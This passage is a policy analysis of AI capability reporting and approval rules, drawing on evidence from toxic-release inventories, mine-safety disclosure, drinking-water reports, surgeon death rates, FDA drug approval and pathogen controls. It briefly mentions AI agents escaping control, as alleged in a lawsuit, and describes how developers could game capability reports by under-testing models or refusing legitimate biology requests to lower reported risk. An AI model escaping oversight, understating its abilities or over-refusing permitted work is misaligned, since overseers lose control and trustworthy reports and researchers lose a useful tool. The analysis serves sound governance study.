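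Different tests of the same model can support opposite conclusions. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work. The US government's testing body, CAISI, found it less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking. Both findings could be true, but a regulator who read only one might set the wrong permission tier.

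Reports would be more useful if they included the computing budget, tools and safeguards used for each result, and marked any score that was only a minimum. Outside testers should keep some tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and include some tasks long enough that even the strongest models fail. Better tests matter most for rules that depend on test results, such as an adaptive speed limit or a power to block a release.

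### Which gaps weaken safety, slowing or both

| Gap | Safety gain | Slowing | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals and open-weight models | Weakened once they catch up | Weakened if users switch | Use the lag to repair systems, and coordinate rules |
| Internal deployment | Weakened, because accidents can begin inside the company | Weakened for research, but not for public release | Duties triggered by internal use, with inspection |
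| Capability gained after the report | Weakened | Mostly unaffected | Retesting, and limits on actions |
| Unreliable measurement | Weakened | Too short or too long if the rule depends on results | Private, longer tests with stated conditions |

Under a fixed waiting period, users fare worst when a model gains capabilities later and its tests are misleading, because they bear the full delay for less protection. Open-weight models cause less of this problem because they reduce both what users lose by waiting and what the restriction prevents.

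Internal deployment is the most serious gap if the aim is to slow AI development, because delaying a model's release does not stop its developer from using it internally. It is also the gap that a government can do the most to close alone, since only a few companies are involved and it can regulate them. Open-weight models limit how long access restrictions stay useful, and no single government can change that for models released abroad.

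## Other industries: mandatory disclosure

A developer that has to publish a capability report still decides whether to release its model, so the report makes people safer only if having to publish it changes what the developer does. Governments have also required disclosure from factories, mines, water utilities and heart surgeons. Bennear and Olmstead write in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that disclosure appeals to officials because they hope it will make firms behave better without a large administrative burden on the government.

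Disclosure works only if someone reads the report, can compare it with other reports, and can punish or reward the firm. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, adds that the information must be new to these readers. Food labels meet these conditions easily, because a shopper can compare two packets and buy the healthier one. Pollution reports may not meet them, because people who live near a refinery often cannot affect its profits.

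| Regime | Who produces the figures | What changed | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories, using their own estimates | Reported releases fell 46% in 11 years, partly for other reasons | Paperwork |
| Mine safety in company accounts | Mostly federal inspectors | Citations fell 11% and injuries 13% | Coal output per hour of work fell 7.1% |
| Drinking-water reports | Utilities, testing against legal limits | Health violations fell by about a third | Not measured |
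| Heart surgeons' death rates | States, adjusting for patients' health | Deaths after surgery fell, but sicker heart patients did worse | Hospital spending rose about 4% |

### Toxic releases

In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release into the air, water and land each year. The rule covers factories with at least ten full-time employees that make or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Most of these releases are legal, and the rule does not limit them.

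*Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that factories' reported toxic releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Most of the fall came in the first five years, when some factories could still make quick, inexpensive changes. Factories' total toxic waste, most of which they recycle or treat, rose by 5% from 1991 to 1999. But manufacturing output grew by 48% in those years, so waste per unit of output fell by nearly 30%.

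Some of the reported fall in releases may not be real. Factories can choose among four methods of estimating their releases, and the most common one relies heavily on assumptions and subjective judgement, according to the Sierra Club (2023), an environmental group. A factory could therefore report less pollution just by changing its method. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones. This evidence does not show how much of the 46% fall is doubtful.

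The real reductions also had other causes. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to rivers and lakes. One closed, one cut production because demand was weak, and one installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. Bui found that oil refineries' toxic releases fell largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of disclosure by leaving out the chemicals that other laws cover. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* points out that those laws can also change a factory's inputs or production process, and so its releases of other chemicals.

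It's not clear which readers put pressure on the factories. Earlier studies had found that polluters' share prices fell when the data came out, but Bui found no reliable fall for oil companies after correcting a statistical error in those studies. She thinks state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules, were the readers most likely to have made a difference. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let people look up and rank polluters near their homes. The head of the chemical industry's trade association warned members that they would have to make further cuts, but by then most of the fall in pollution had happened.

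There are few estimates of the regime's cost. According to Logomasini's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2010), the EPA calculated that letting more firms use a shorter form would save 165,000 hours of paperwork. That equals about 80 people working full time for a year, but it includes only the work the change would remove. The EPA expected that the longer form would still cover 99% of releases, but *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that many communities could lose information.

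### Mine safety in company accounts

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, American companies must also tell investors within four business days.

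All this information was already public. The mine regulator had published inspection results online since 2000, but it listed them mine by mine, often under a subsidiary's name. The new rule added up each owner's record and put it where investors, analysts and journalists would see it. Senior managers also had to certify it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Minor citations fell too, although only serious ones had to appear in the accounts, which suggests that the drop was not just inspectors becoming more lenient about citations that would be disclosed. The injury figures are also hard to manipulate,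 because they include only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week.

Public anger after the explosion might have affected listed companies more than private ones. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed another mining disaster and applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded to that law in much the same way, which makes anger a less likely explanation for the later difference between them.

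The study is especially useful because it measures output as well as safety. Coal mines under the rule produced 7.1% less per hour of work. Christensen and colleagues assume that labour accounts for an eighth of revenue, so the slowdown cost about 0.9% of revenue. (The abstract gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which does not match the calculation.)

By a rough calculation from these figures, a coal company with 1,000 full-time miners would spend about $3.5 million more on labour each year and have about two fewer serious injuries, at a little under $2 million per injury avoided. The calculation uses the average injury rate for all types of mine. Coal mines are more dangerous and improved more, so their cost per injury avoided was probably lower.

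The SEC had expected low compliance costs because companies could copy the information from the regulator's website. Most of the cost seems to have come from working more safely. A disclosure rule for AI might likewise slow developers down without requiring them to wait for anything. If the rule cost them almost nothing, that might be because they had changed very little.

Investors were probably among the readers whose reactions mattered. Before the rule, share prices barely moved when the regulator posted an imminent-danger order. After the rule took effect, they fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in companies that announced such orders, and funds that promise socially responsible investment reduced them most.

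### Drinking water

A 1996 law requires American water utilities to give customers an annual report that lists any violations of water standards. The smallest utilities only have to provide it on request. Those with more than 500 customers must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 must mail it. The first reports covered 1998.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water utilities in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30–44%. Severe health violations fell by 40–57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) used data on 46,900 utilities nationwide and found that having to publish a report cut health violations by about 33%, from roughly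 one every eight years at each utility to one every twelve. The effect lasted through 2001, when the data end. Mailing the report or putting it online had no consistent additional effect.

The national result depends partly on larger utilities. When Baker and colleagues left out utilities with more than 10,000 customers and adjusted for size, they could no longer detect an effect.

The reports' success is surprising because customers cannot switch to another water supplier. Political pressure also seems an unlikely explanation, since utilities responded about equally whatever their customers' income or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that preparing the reports led utilities to improve how they worked. But the same pattern could appear if managers disliked sending customers bad news. Either way, disclosure can apparently change an organisation even if few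 readers punish it.

Utilities may also avoid recording a health violation by skipping a test when they expect a bad result and accepting a procedural violation instead, according to a research proposal on Grantome, a database of grants. Baker and colleagues cite evidence of strategic sampling in Massachusetts but could not check for it nationally. Federal auditors found that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to the EPA but only 16% of monitoring violations. Missed tests were therefore much less likely than contaminated water to appear in the national data.

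Baker and colleagues did test whether utilities manipulated the results in another way, by adding more disinfectant. This kills more bacteria but can create chemicals that may cause cancer. They found no increase in violations for those chemicals, although such violations were rare and the government did not yet regulate some of the chemicals.

### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, first by hospital and then also by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons knew more about their patients than the statisticians did, so they could still improve their figures by refusing risky cases.

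Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 15% die. The overall death rate is 4.6%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 3.4%, although the surgeon is no more skilled. If 25% of such patients die without surgery, turning the ten away causes one more death on average. An accurate adjustment for illness would correct the published rate, but the states could adjust only for what they could observe.

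*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Among patients who had bypass surgery in the two states, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point compared with other states, but surgeons were also operating on healthier patients than before. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published rates.

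Dranove and colleagues tested whether care had improved by studying everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals could not easily choose these patients. Bypass operations became more common, but only among healthier patients. Patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse. The share who returned with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 9.4%, and more of them had another heart attack. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4%, though the rise was not statistically reliable in a comparison of the two states with only neighbouring ones.

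One benefit of the policy was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that publishing the rates reduced patients' welfare overall, at least at first. Their data cover at most the first four years, so surgeons may have improved later, or the worst may have stopped operating.

### Counting harm and predicting it

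Pollution, injuries and surgical deaths happen before anyone reports them, but a capability report is a prediction of what people could do with a model, sometimes including a disaster that has never happened. This makes a false report much harder to expose. Mines under the Dodd-Frank rule had about 1.5 serious injuries a year for every 100 workers, so a large company's injury record would soon contradict a false claim of safety. If one AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 3% chance, their chances of a clean record after ten years are 90% and 74%. Their records would therefore be weak evidence of which one had described its risks honestly.

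Readers of capability reports may also reward the wrong result. A developer might win customers by reporting that its model finds software flaws better than any rival's, whereas a factory does not win customers by reporting more pollution.

The effects of disclosure on mines and water utilities do not predict how much capability reports would reduce the risk from AI. In both cases the government also had standards that firms could violate, and federal inspectors visited the mines. A capability report is closer to the Toxics Release Inventory, because the firm produces its own figures and can choose how to produce them. The effect of disclosure is also least certain for that inventory.

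AI incident reports resemble the mine data more than capability reports do, because they count things that have already happened. The evidence therefore supports publishing incident figures more strongly than publishing capability reports. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite. It makes developers publish reports on their models but keeps individual incident reports confidential.

Incident figures would need a common unit. A count, like the number of escapes alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, means little unless readers know how long the agents ran. The mining industry counts injuries per 200,000 hours of work, and AI companies could count escapes per million hours of agent activity. Even then, a company with better monitoring would find more escapes and might look less safe, so auditors would have to check how well each company detects them.

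Information can have more effect when it is published in a convenient place, and this finding from mining probably does apply to AI. A government could require developers to report a few of the same tests in the same format, collect the results in one place and have a senior executive at each company sign them. This would add little work and would let customers, insurers and officials compare companies.

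The improvement at water utilities might also carry over to AI companies, though probably less to the leading developers, because they already test their models. Newer companies might learn more from having to test theirs. But the utilities had reported violations to the government for years before they had to tell their customers, so publication may change behaviour even where testing is routine.

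### How developers could improve their figures

A developer could leave difficult cases out of its report, as the surgeons did. It might test a model with little computing power or without useful tools, or report only on its public models. Like a water utility, it could also put off a test it expected to go badly. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because AI tests can understate a model's abilities even when the testers are honest.

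Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of only those who have a particular operation, because doctors have less control over who falls ill. For AI, the equivalent would be to cover every model above a set level of capability, including those a company uses only internally. Outside evaluators would choose the tasks, and the report would have to list any test the developer skipped.

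Some ways of improving the figures would harm legitimate users. Suppose a law required companies to publish how often their models help with dangerous requests in biology. Companies could lower that number most easily by refusing more borderline requests, many of them from researchers working on vaccines or diagnosis. Those researchers would lose a useful tool, much as the sicker heart patients lost treatment. A report should therefore also state how often the model refuses legitimate requests, measured on examples the developer has not seen.

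## Other industries: approval before sale

Under an approval rule, a company may wait years for permission to sell a product or drop it before applying. American law has required approval of new medicines since 1938, so there is a long record of how much time approval takes, what it costs and how often approved medicines turn out to be dangerous.

### Two kinds of mistake

An authority can approve a harmful product, or it can delay or refuse a good one. A longer review usually reduces the chance of approving a harmful product but increases the losses from keeping good ones off the market.

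Suppose an agency reviews 100 medicines a year. Five are harmful, and each of the other 95 saves five lives a month once it is on sale. If every review takes a month longer, 475 more people die waiting for those medicines. If the extra month lets the agency catch one more harmful medicine, which would have killed 300 people before anyone withdrew it, the longer review still leads to a net loss of 175 lives. If that medicine would have killed 1,000 people, the longer review saves 525 lives on balance.

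Newspapers could print the names of the 300, but nobody could identify the 475, because each would appear to have died of an ordinary illness. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad product than delaying a good one.

The American drug law of 1962 shows how strongly people react to visible mistakes. Congress passed it partly because the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Yet *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) points out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. Some American doctors had received the drug for experiments, and the new law did tighten control of human trials. But its main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which had little to do with birth defects.

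Official records also list approved drugs that were later withdrawn, but not good drugs that arrived late. The FDA withdrew less than 2% of the drugs it approved between 1950 and 2011, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. Withdrawal rates are also hard to interpret. In Canada, the share of new drugs later withdrawn stayed at about 4% for those approved between 1990 and 2009. *How safe are new drugs?* notes that reports of adverse reactions rose about ninefold from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Reviews may have become less strict, or monitoring may not have improved despite the extra reports.

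### Peltzman's estimate of the 1962 law

Before 1962, a company had to show that a drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object within a fixed period of at most 180 days. A law passed that year also required evidence that the drug was effective, gave the FDA power over clinical trials and removed the time limit. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

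To estimate how many drugs would have appeared under the old law, Peltzman assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect more prescriptions, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number of drugs they want and the number that exist. When he fitted this model to the years 1948–62, it closely matched the rises and falls in the number of new drugs, including a drop from 63 new compounds in 1959 to 27 just before the law. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

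He then valued the missing drugs by their *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would pay for something and what it costs them. A patient who would pay $10 for a drug that costs $6 loses $4 if it never appears. Peltzman measured demand by comparing new drugs' prices with those of older drugs for the same conditions, so his estimate partly accounts for the next-best treatment. He estimated that the drugs missing from a single year cost buyers $42 million a year. He treated this loss as permanent and discounted it at 10%, which gives a present value of $42 million / 0.10 = $420 million.

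Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. If people had been buying many such drugs before 1962, sales should have fallen as they learned the drugs didn't work. But sales held up well over a new drug's first four years, and he put the waste at only $0.4 million in the first year. He estimated the net loss at $330–400 million for every year the law was in force, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, but warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

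The weakest assumption is that four years of use reveals whether a drug works. Many illnesses get better on their own, so doctors and patients can credit a useless drug for years. Peltzman did compare buyers' choices with the judgments of hospitals, state drug panels and the American Medical Association, which also suggested that few new drugs were ineffective. The estimate leaves out safety, so it cannot show whether the law was worthwhile overall.

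### Other reasons for the fall in new drugs

Peltzman's model includes only the demand for drugs, so it counts any other change after 1962 that made new drugs harder to develop as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several possible changes. Companies may already have found the easier drugs in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required, and better science had made safety testing more thorough and more expensive.

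The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. If most of the missing drugs had been minor ones, the average market share of the remaining drugs should have risen. It fell from about 0.09% for new compounds introduced in 1957–61 to about 0.07% for those introduced in 1967–71, so the law did not simply remove the drugs that few people wanted.

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from that of the other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. Scientific difficulties and the fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries.

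| New compounds discovered per $10 million of research (1963 dollars) | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 0.4 | About sixfold |
| Britain | 4.1 | 1.4 | About threefold |

If the British fall reflects every cause except the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug. More careful versions of the comparison gave an increase of 1.8 to 2.3 times, which is a little over a third of the total rise in cost. The British figures before 1962 cover only two years, so the starting point is uncertain. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. Some of the British fall therefore came from regulation too, so the comparison probably understates the law's effect.

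These results lower Peltzman's estimate but don't overturn it. If companies had spent the same on research but each compound had cost 1.8 to 2.3 times less, they would have introduced about 29–37 compounds a year instead of 16. Peltzman's model predicted 41.

The FDA's average approval time also rose, from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. But most of the expense of an approval rule comes from the tests a company has to run before it applies, as *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out. A fast decision does not reduce that expense. For AI, testing would add little expense if an authority accepted the tests developers already run, and much more if it demanded the equivalent of clinical trials.

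### Paying for faster reviews

By 1991 a new drug spent an average of 33 months under review. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications in return for meeting deadlines. Since 1997 the deadlines have been ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one (Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008)). The FDA promises to meet them for 90% of applications. By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average still exceeded the deadlines, partly because each deadline covers only one decision, and a company whose application is refused can improve it and submit it again.

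In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the benefits of this speed. Companies gained $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion, which together is equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues counted every drug that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that none of these drugs would have been sold under the old system and that none had helped anyone. Under these assumptions, the law led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, well below the smallest estimate of the gain.

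That ceiling depends on knowing how many people the withdrawn drugs killed. The FDA's database of adverse reactions misses many of these deaths because it contains only the cases that someone chooses to report. The most important example is the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000–140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life, even the lower figure means more than 600,000 years lost, about twice the largest estimate of the law's benefit. A senior FDA official dismissed the estimated deaths as the output of a mathematical model.

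It is also unclear whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. If Graham's lower figure is right, the law did more harm than good only if faster review raised the chance of approving Vioxx by at least a quarter to a half, depending on the estimate of the benefit. Nobody knows how much the law changed that chance. Because a single popular drug could cancel the gain from faster review, I would not call that gain secure.

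### Decisions made at the deadline

Deadlines can also change how reviewers decide. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues studied the approval times of all new compounds the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Many approvals came just before the deadline (Harvard News Office, 2008). Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, including Vioxx, were four to five times as likely to be withdrawn or receive a serious safety warning as those approved earlier or after the deadline, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*.

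The FDA disputed the finding and found errors in the data. Carpenter corrected them and maintained that the conclusion held. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, or about 13 drugs, had a severe safety problem (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, so the original fourfold or fivefold difference deserves little weight.

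Drugs approved early may be safer simply because they were easy cases. That explains less well why drugs that missed the deadline also had fewer problems in the original analysis, since they were presumably at least as difficult. A more natural explanation is that some reviewers with doubts approved the drug to meet the deadline, while others took more time.

A deadline for AI review might put more pressure on officials, depending on what happens when they miss it. If the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market. Under the House bill with a 30-day review, a government that missed the deadline would lose its chance to stop the model's release. Reviewers with unanswered questions would have to object, request the one available extension or let the release go ahead. It would help to allow a further extension when they can name a specific unresolved danger, though a cautious agency might then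 extend every review.

Another way to save time is to approve a product early and require further tests afterwards, but the maker has less reason to finish them quickly once the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out such tests.

### Lighter reviews for lower risks

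An agency can also save time by reviewing fewer products closely. Medical devices need full approval, including laboratory tests and clinical investigations, if they are in Class III, the most innovative and risky group (Carpenter 2024, in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Lower classes face lighter requirements. The benefit depends on putting each device in the right class, because a dangerous device moved to a lower class would skip the review that might have caught the danger.

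Generic drugs are a favourable case for lighter rules because they copy medicines that doctors have used for years. In 2017 Congress renewed the fees that fund reviews of generics, and manufacturers faced lower barriers to producing them. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that many more generics then entered the market and prices dropped. Easier copying discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more from competition than they lost. Lower prices do not show whether the copies were as safe as the originals, but reviewers could at least compare each one with a known product.

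An AI model that differs little from an approved one might qualify for a similar short review. Regulators would find it difficult to decide which models qualify, because a small change in training or software can add a dangerous ability. Basing classes on use would avoid some of this difficulty. A developer could release a model immediately for drafting letters while waiting for approval to offer its hacking tools.

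Nuclear power and aviation offer further models. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that a nuclear developer needs permission to build a reactor and then a licence to run it, while an aircraft maker needs approval of a design and separate approval to manufacture copies. An early checkpoint can cover development inside an AI company, which a release review misses. The cost of such a rule is hard to establish from reactor prices alone, because designs, wages and interest rates may change in the same years that safety rules tighten. Grabowski and colleagues had the same difficulty with drugs, and could address it only because Britain had changed its rules less.

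### Where the drug comparison fails

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as required testing plus a regulator's veto that depends on the results. The two parts strengthen each other. A company runs better tests because it cannot sell without convincing the regulator. It also has reason to behave well because it will need permission for its next product. Audits or published reports without a veto give the regulator less influence over how companies test.

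Approval before sale needs a clearly defined product. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so a regulator can pool results from thousands of people. But companies and users can retrain an AI model, connect it to tools or build new software around it. After each change, someone has to decide whether the result is still the approved product and whether evidence about the earlier version still applies. The business that makes a risky change may be a customer with no access to the developer's test data.

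A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves can copy an AI model that has never gone on sale. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should apply to large training runs or data centres as well as to release.

Testing works best when regulators know what to look for. Liver damage is a common danger with new drugs, and doctors have established ways to detect it and estimate its frequency. Experts can describe some AI harms but cannot estimate their probability, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. There may also be harms that nobody has yet imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008. Those stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices, so passing them did not show that an institution could withstand the fall that came.

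Drug trials also have the advantage of large samples. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000. A test of 3,000 AI conversations without a particular failure supports the same limit, but people may have a billion conversations with the model. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would then happen about a thousand times, and the test would almost certainly have missed it.

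Harm from AI can also spread beyond its users. A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, so a country can protect its own patients by refusing approval. A model that helps someone release a pathogen or attack a shared network can injure people in countries that never approved it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines. Without them, a strict country could give up a model's benefits and still suffer the harm.

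Some of these objections have weakened since 2024. Testers now measure how often models complete specific hacking tasks, so a regulator would have a known danger and a success rate. Regulators are much further from having either for loss of control. The industry also remains small enough to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell thought that a concentrated industry might make approval feasible, and they expected that regulators could find unreported models more easily because training requires enormous computing power.

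### Building an approval system gradually

Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approving AI before sale may not exist yet, and that lighter rules could help create them. American drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Later laws required safety review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Researchers developed the methods for judging drugs over the same decades.

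For AI, registration, reporting and incident records could come first. Regulators would learn which changes to a model matter, which tests predict trouble and which companies take part. Standard tests would let them compare results across models. SB 53 starts this process, but its incident reports contain too little technical detail for regulators to learn much from them.

The history of drug regulation also weakens the fear that countries will always compete by lowering their standards. European countries once demanded less evidence than the United States but gradually moved towards the American approach. That took decades, and in the meantime patients in different countries had different protection.

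In an early draft of his analysis, Carpenter suggested that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a government would commit to less by trying one. This supports a limited approval rule with an expiry date, perhaps for hacking functions alone. The argument is weaker for an agency with thousands of staff and an industry built around its procedures. Carpenter and Ezell also admit that the worst harm could happen before the rules are ready, which is the main weakness of learning gradually.

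### Review times and AI releases

Opus models came out six to ten weeks apart in 2026, and the first release of GPT-6 Astra came eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6. At that pace, reviews as long as those for drugs would leave users many versions behind. The last two columns apply the earlier delay formula, the first assuming that benefits double every year and the second that they grow by 20% a year.

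| Length of review | Months | New Opus models in that time | Benefit lost, fast growth | Benefit lost, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House AI bill, with extension | 2 | About 1 | 11% | 3% |
| FDA deadline, priority drug | 6 | 3–4 | 29% | 9% |
| FDA deadline, standard drug | 10 | 4–7 | 44% | 14% |
| FDA average, 2001 | 19 | 8–14 | 67% | 25% |
| FDA average, 1991 | 33 | 14–24 | 85% | 39% |

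An AI agency need not be this slow, because many tests of a model take days or weeks, whereas FDA reviewers work through a large file of trial results and manufacturing data. But Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may move too slowly for AI, even though they favour approval rules and think American courts would probably accept them.

A ten-month review would also take longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed models at hacking, so it would do little to stop attackers unless it covered open-weight models too.

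The number of reviewers matters as much as the deadline. If each of the five to ten American frontier developers submits a new model every two months and a review takes ten months, the agency has 25–50 models under review at once, compared with five to ten if a review takes two months. An agency that falls behind faces a growing queue, and a deadline without enough reviewers would then force it to approve models hastily or refuse them without explanation.

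The user-fee law combined money for reviewers with deadlines, so its record cannot show how much either would have achieved alone. Together they cut review times by more than a third. Conclusions about whether safety suffered depend mostly on how one counts Vioxx. Critics also worry that an agency that relies on companies for its budget may be reluctant to refuse them. A fixed annual charge on every frontier developer would reduce that worry, since the agency would receive the same amount whatever it decided.

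Of the three features, lighter review classes fit AI best in principle, because they exempt low-risk uses from the wait without rushing the review of dangerous ones. The record on generic drugs supports such classes when a new product closely resembles a familiar one. A frontier model with new abilities doesn't, and for such models the drug record favours well-staffed review teams that can miss a deadline when they have a specific reason.

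## Other industries: restricted access and staged permits

A government can also let people use a product while controlling who uses it, where and in what quantity. Such rules resemble permission tiers and vetted access for AI more closely than approval before sale does, because much of the benefit can continue while the restriction is in force. How much of the benefit continued varies across the rules for dangerous pathogens, a psychiatric drug, methamphetamine ingredients and driverless cars.

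### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. He had faked a laboratory's letterhead and given his home address. The supplier became suspicious only when he called to complain about the wait, and the police later found the vials unopened in his glove compartment. Buying plague bacteria was legal, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American rules on *select agents*, the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list, to this case. Morse works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs part of the select agent programme, and he co-chaired the committee that designed it.

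From 1997, laboratories that sent or received a listed pathogen had to register. After anthrax spores sent by post killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the strain. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had never sent or received the strain did not have to register. New laws in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to laboratories that only held a listed pathogen, and required a background check on everyone with access. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it denied access to 18 people in 2024.

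The programme's effect on safety is hard to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases but none of theft. A government report obtained by the campaign group Judicial Watch (2022) also lists no thefts in 2020. But thefts may have been just as rare before the rules. The 2001 spores presumably came from a federal laboratory, and a background check offers limited protection against someone who already has permission. People with some training can also isolate many of the listed pathogens from nature. Morse accepts that the rules are more useful for pathogens such as smallpox, which no longer circulates.

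The burden on honest researchers is better documented. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
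|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research also became more expensive on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover. If the costs of anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have risen at the same rate, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The rules probably do not explain all of that, since both pathogens were on the same list but their costs rose by very different amounts. Morse notes that Dias and colleagues did not allow for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal studies in high-security laboratories. Funding also jumped after 2001, and new projects take time to produce papers.

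The number of papers in the field rose, more institutions took part, and new scientists arrived, though many soon left. International collaboration grew in Ebola research but fell in some anthrax research.

*Biosecurity laws hobble research*, by Grant, reports that several researchers complained in interviews of overwhelming paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter its most secure area. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to start training in a less secure one. The Army adds its own checks, so the national rules account for only part of that wait. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades. Still, 93.4% of investigators in a later survey thought the government should regulate these agents.

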